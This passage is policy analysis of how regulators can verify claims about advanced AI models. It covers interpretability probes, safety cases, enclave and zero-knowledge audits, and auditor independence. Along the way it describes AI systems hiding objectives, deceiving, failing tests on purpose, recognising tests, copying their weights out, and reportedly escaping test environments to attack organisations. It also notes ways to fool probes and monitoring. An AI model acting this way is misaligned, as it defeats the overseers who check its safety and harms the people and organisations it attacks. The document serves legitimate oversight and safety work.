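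In the case of SB-53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, the supposed requirement is their own inference. They list the law's explicit requirements as a report on how the developer assesses catastrophic risk and a 15-day window for reporting critical incidents. They then infer that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can establish the absence of dangerous properties, and go on to describe absence of hidden objectives as a claim "the statute requires". But a developer could write a meaningful report that says it looked for hidden objectives, found none and cannot rule them out.

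In an appendix, Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators often require a careful process when complete verification is impossible. They still object that the claims in legal texts exceed what such a process can deliver. This objection fits the AI Act poorly but does apply to some of the claims developers make under it. The Act does not require proof, but a provider must justify its judgement that the risk of losing control is acceptable. If the justification relies mainly on tests that found no hidden objectives, the AI Office has good reason to call it fragile.

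### Coding the 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu base their claim of a worldwide audit gap on a table of 21 laws, guidelines and other documents. They rate 16 amber and three red. The red ones are a group of AI Act articles on high-risk systems, SB-53, and SB-1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, and a United Nations resolution has no rating. In their discussion, they mention four red rows, apparently because they count SB-1047 twice.

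The ratings do not follow from the definition. Nine rows assume only behavioural access, the lowest level, which every outside evaluator has. By definition they have no gap, so they should be green, yet eight are amber and AI Verify is only partly green. SB-53 and Article 55 both assume behavioural access plus documents, but SB-53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu explain the red rating by the evidence they think SB-53's claims would need, not the evidence the law accepts. The colours therefore mostly reflect their view that behavioural evidence can't show that something is absent, so the table isn't independent support for that view.

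The row for the Code of Practice also seems wrong. It lists only behavioural access, but the Code (Samwald and colleagues) provides for both outside evaluators and the provider's own team to receive, as appropriate, activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. "As appropriate" gives providers a lot of discretion, and evaluators may not get such access in practice. But that would be a failure to use what the Code allows, and the AI Office could press for more access without new legislation.

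Seth and Sankarapu checked four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest, including the Code. They report that their main finding would hold even if other people rated the five most debatable rows differently. But their test still assumes that these documents require proof of absence, which is the point in dispute.

### Evidence from inside the model

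Two models with the same test results differ internally if only one has a hidden objective. Interpretability researchers try to find such differences by examining a model's internal computations. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept, such as deception, from the model's activations.

Seth and Sankarapu report that probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a probe would be useful in a test where deception is common, but in ordinary use it would raise mostly false alarms. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 97 of these and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. Such a probe may also miss a hidden objective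 that is inactive during the test.

In another 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with interpretability tools did better than a team that was denied access to the data. As Seth and Sankarapu describe the experiment, access to the data may explain much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

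The cited 2026 results are mixed. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activations into separate concepts, and found that they did no better than random baselines on some tasks. Ronge and colleagues found that steering a model with such concepts was fragile. More encouragingly, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an audit before release can catch an overt saboteur, though such a model is easier to catch than one that conceals its aims well. Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for auditing models with hidden behaviours.

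Seth and Sankarapu themselves write that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They propose a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A linear probe predicts whether a prompt triggers the behaviour in question.
2. Activation patching replaces some internal values and shows which parts of the network the behaviour depends on.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant structure appeared during that training.

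An independent verifier would repeat the work under secure conditions, test it against thresholds set in advance, and publish the result even if the work missed them. The probe, for example, would need to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such verification is practical today for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but full tests are not yet practical for models above 405 billion.

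Seth and Sankarapu restrict the trial to claims that a verifier can check on a held-out set of prompts, such as the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. Behavioural tests already measure refusals fairly well. The trial would not test the claims that motivated it, because nobody can label prompts to show whether an unknown objective is present. A successful trial would show that the tools can explain a known behaviour, but would leave open whether they can rule out a hidden objective.

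Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a provider could also train its model to produce favorable probe results. Using three methods makes this harder. They recommend that, if the trial fails, governments ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting a weaker substitute, which is sensible advice even if nobody runs the trial.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on checkable evidence. Its main advantage here is that a developer does not have to prove the absence of hidden objectives if other parts of the argument are strong enough.

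Suppose a laboratory wants to show that a coding agent will not copy its own parameters to an outside server while staff use it. Its safety case might combine three arguments.

| Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unable to do it | It failed on realistic practice servers, although testers gave it good tools | It failed on purpose |
| The agent would not try | It made no attempt in tests designed to tempt it | It recognised the tests |
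| The surrounding software would stop it | Network controls blocked every transfer that human testers attempted | The testers overlooked a route to the internet |

If a model can recognise tests, the arguments about its ability and its intent could both fail, so a reader should not multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent. The evidence about network controls doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because people tried to get past the controls themselves. But those people need to be at least as resourceful as the model, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve at hacking.

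Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for moderate, well-defined risks, but they object when a case relies only on test results to show that a hidden property is absent. They treat containment arguments as a complement to evidence about the model, since containment limits damage only while the controls hold. For a regulator, a claim about containment is often more useful than one about the model, because an outsider can inspect and attack a network control today.

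The Code's Model Report comes close to a safety case, since the provider must justify its judgement and list the conditions that would overturn it. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Such a case can be as selective as any other company document, so the AI Office would learn most from the evidence the company considered and rejected.

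### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Containment became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July) that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later.

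The Commission first used those powers to request information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

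Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. It reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each bring a fine, even without any other breach.

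On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's response that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

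The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research activities. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during tests. If the exemption applies, a developer could face no penalty under the Act for letting an unreleased model attack other companies, although other laws, such as computer misuse laws, might apply. The exemption would be harder to invoke for tests of a model already on the market.

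The Code offers the Commission some support. Both companies signed it, and it commits them to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Its security measures for unreleased models include sandboxes, which isolate a running model, and signatories must report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. The Commission could use the Code to argue that the companies knew what good practice required. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, so the Commission would still have to show that Article 55 applied to the tests.

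In this case, the Commission does not need to decide whether either model had a hidden objective. Like a claim that a model has no hidden objective, a claim that a test environment has no route to the internet asserts an absence, but one recorded connection to an outside server refutes it. Network logs kept outside the models' reach could show when each model got out of the test environment, what it contacted and how long the company took to notice.

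## Audits run in sealed hardware, and the independence of the checker

A regulator who doubts a company's test result may want to repeat the test. But the company won't hand over the model's weights (its trained parameters) because a rival could copy them, and the tester won't share the questions because the company could train its next model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a protected part of a processor, where neither side can see the other's material.

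Engineers call this protected part a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the computer's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the enclave's software by its hash. The signing key never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the statement can include a fresh number from the person checking it, so the operator cannot reuse an old attestation.

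### How a sealed audit works

Suppose a regulator wants an outside auditor to confirm the loan company's rate of wrong rejections. The audit would run as follows:

1. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that links the key to that software.
2. The loan company and the auditor each check the statement. The company then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and application files, so that only this enclave can open them.
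3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the test code from interfering with the enclave's other software.
4. The enclave releases one overall result, such as 20 rejections in 1,500 files, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the files.
5. The attestation goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

The paper's pseudocode leaves the result out of the signed data. This is probably a mistake, since the text includes the result, but an engineer who copied the pseudocode would let the computer's operator publish a different result beside a valid signature.

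| Party | What it must trust |
|---|---|
| Loan company | The hardware keeps the model secret, and the published software releases only the result |
| Auditor | The same hardware and software keep the test files secret |
| Regulator | The chip signs only true statements, and the auditor chose a suitable test |

All three therefore depend on the hardware's maker. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also ran the cloud service. This dependence is a risk because researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from different makers and let the regulator decide which signature to believe. But that would put the model in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak it.

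### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke harmful answers). The enclave had four processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models.

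| Measure | Enclave | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares ordinary processor cores with the GPU.

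Memory limits forced the researchers to compress the model. A company could audit a compressed copy, sell the original, and separately attest that the copy came from the original, but this would not show that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the original, partly because of other differences in the setup. A 2% bound on one version's errors would therefore not automatically hold for the other.

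### What researchers have built since

Newer GPUs can run as enclaves too, which removes most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with and without the protection. Well-configured models ran about 1–3% slower, but unsuitable software settings raised the slowdown to 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor of this technology, and they tested its speed but not its security.

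In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a "double-blind" evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in which both the model and the prompts were secret. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, tested the Gemini model with prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

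Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announce in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method can "cryptographically verify" that each side's material stays private. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*. They planned to let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts used only approved functions that cannot send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition proved too difficult, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect.

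The usual argument for enclaves is that cheating would require the cloud operator and the chip maker to collude. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation through its own service, so the evaluators had to place considerable trust in the company they were hiding their prompts from. The paper gives no scores, so it is evidence that the procedure can run, not that Gemini is safe.

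*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) extends the idea to properties that a benchmark cannot measure. An AI auditor reads private code and reports, for example, whether the code does what a research paper describes. The experiments only emulated the enclave. A real enclave's attestation would identify the auditing program but would not show that its answer was right.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

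A zero-knowledge proof could do a similar job without an enclave. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then expresses the whole test run as equations and answers random challenges about them. A false result would almost certainly fail a challenge, so the auditor can rely on the mathematics instead of a chip maker. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that needs 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters to process 2,048 tokens. It also lists a newer system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model, about 20 times faster per token.

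Even slow proofs may be fast enough for an occasional audit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof takes about 131 seconds per 512-token input, although this figure is partly interpolated and covers only some of the model's operations. At that rate, 1,500 inputs would take about 55 hours on one GPU. The method keeps the weights secret, but the company sees the test questions because it must run the model on them to produce the proof.

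*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks only randomly chosen paths through the network, cutting proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method can detect that a provider used a substantially different model, but it gives weaker guarantees than a full proof and reveals some of the model's internal values.

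### What a signed result leaves open

An attestation shows that a specific test gave a certain result on a specific model, but not that the test's labels were correct. An enclave could have correctly attested the result of the loan company's first test, even though the lending trial later exposed errors in the loan officers' labels. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) accordingly treats zero-knowledge proofs as something auditors can use in a compliance decision, not as the decision itself.

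A company could also audit many versions and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. To detect this in a sealed audit, a regulator would need a record of every audit the company started, including those it abandoned.

The company might also sell a different model from the one it submitted for audit. Anchuri and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one on customers. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the deployed model in an enclave as well. The enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one, and each answer carries an attestation linking it to the model and its audit score. An applicant rejected by the model could then prove which version made the decision.

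Many providers could accept a slowdown of 1–3% to attest deployment. But the attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. If a bank applies its own cut-off to the model's scores outside the enclave, it could double the number of rejections without changing the model's hash.

### Grading the auditor

Someone still has to choose the test and interpret the result. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue for grading three aspects of an AI agent's audit from 0 to 3, rather than simply calling the auditor independent or not.

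| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's tools share with the audited system | Who could have falsified the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, safeguards, software tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own report |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
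| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the records to a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and a separate source of data | Only someone who breaks the enclave or its attestation |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the audited company's model to read the agent's account of its own work. If the company won't disclose which models and tools it uses, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1.

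Shared technology matters because similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults and the AI auditor also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p), with p = 0.1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. If two auditors had the same correlation and each missed 10% of faults, both would miss about 5% of faults. The panel judged generated text, however, and auditors' errors may be correlated differently.

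They also calculate that an internal audit with a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, even when those faults appear in ordinary logs. The figure follows from assumed values, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and no experiment supports it. In the same calculation, one audit with an overall grade of 1 outperforms another with a grade of 2, so a buyer should ask for all three numbers.

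### Levels of assurance for the largest developers

A highly rated auditor may still have seen very little of what it audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers whose models are at most a year behind the best.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an interface, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
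| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and training data, and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

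Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all these developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Sealed tests would strengthen the technical part of such an audit, but establishing whether managers overruled a safety team requires interviews and internal records. Several of the paper's contributors are employees of organisations that sell or promote this kind of work, including AVERI, so its cost estimates and favourable assessment need outside scrutiny.

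### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

Most Annex III systems would not reach even AAL-1, which requires a third party, because their providers assess themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade who controls the auditor, giving this self-assessment ("internal control" in the Act) a 1 and assessment by a notified body a 3. Both grades seem too high. The Act does not require a second team for internal control, so the engineers who built a system could assess it, which would merit a 0. Providers normally choose and pay their notified body, which fits the description of a 2.

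Authorities have stronger powers after a system is on the market. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. The article also lets them obtain the source code through a reasoned request if they need it to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets. For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

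Article 74 mentions source code but not weights, while Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies conditional access to a model's parameters. This matters because a neural network's code may reveal little without its weights. An authority could try to rely on its general powers over products or ask for a sealed audit, which might settle the question without either side disclosing anything.

*Closing the Verification Gap in the EU AI Act*, a contribution to the Commission's online discussion platform Futurium, asserts that authorities have no independent technical means to verify companies' claims and cannot access company systems directly because of trade secrets and data protection. It proposes software that inspects each output before a user sees it, applies legal rules written as code, monitors behaviour over time, and alerts the authority to violations without disclosing the underlying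 data.

The post understates the authorities' legal powers, since trade secrets do not block access under Article 74. Its practical worry is more reasonable, because a right to examine a data set is little use to an authority that has no staff to analyse it. But software that monitors outputs cannot check whether the training data met Article 10 or whether a residual risk is acceptable under Article 9. The company would also run the software, so the authority would need proof, such as an attestation, that nobody had switched it off or weakened its rules. The contributor presents the design as research that still needs expert review.

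NIST also recommends independent assessors, but it neither supplies nor accredits them. Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies. Without such a body, buyers have to judge an assessor's competence themselves.

### The case against more outside checking

Cost is a serious objection to requiring outside checks for small providers. A million dollars is a minor expense for a leading AI developer. But if the loan company needed an audit for each monthly update, it would pay $360,000 a year even at $30,000 per audit, a tenth of the lowest AAL-1 estimate. Experts are also scarce, so if every Annex III system needed an outside assessor, providers might wait months to release a correction, or hire assessors who do little more than check the paperwork. Supporters of internal control can fairly argue that this would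 delay useful products without making them much safer.

Schnabl and colleagues reply that automated sealed audits could shift the cost from regulators to developers, who can better afford it. That would help regulators with small budgets, but not small developers.

The secrecy objection is strongest for audits that go beyond testing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that deep access can expose weights, security plans and trade secrets, and information could spread between companies that share an auditor. Enclaves reduce the risk for weights and test questions, but they don't help when an auditor reads incident reports or interviews staff. For those cases, they suggest controlled rooms, confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks. Companies already accept similar arrangements during mergers, so secrecy is a better argument for restricting how auditors work than for keeping them out.

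Authorities could limit both problems by auditing a few randomly chosen high-risk systems each year, in addition to those that attract complaints. Most providers would then pay nothing for an outside audit in a given year, but all would have a reason to keep their models, test data and raw results ready for one.
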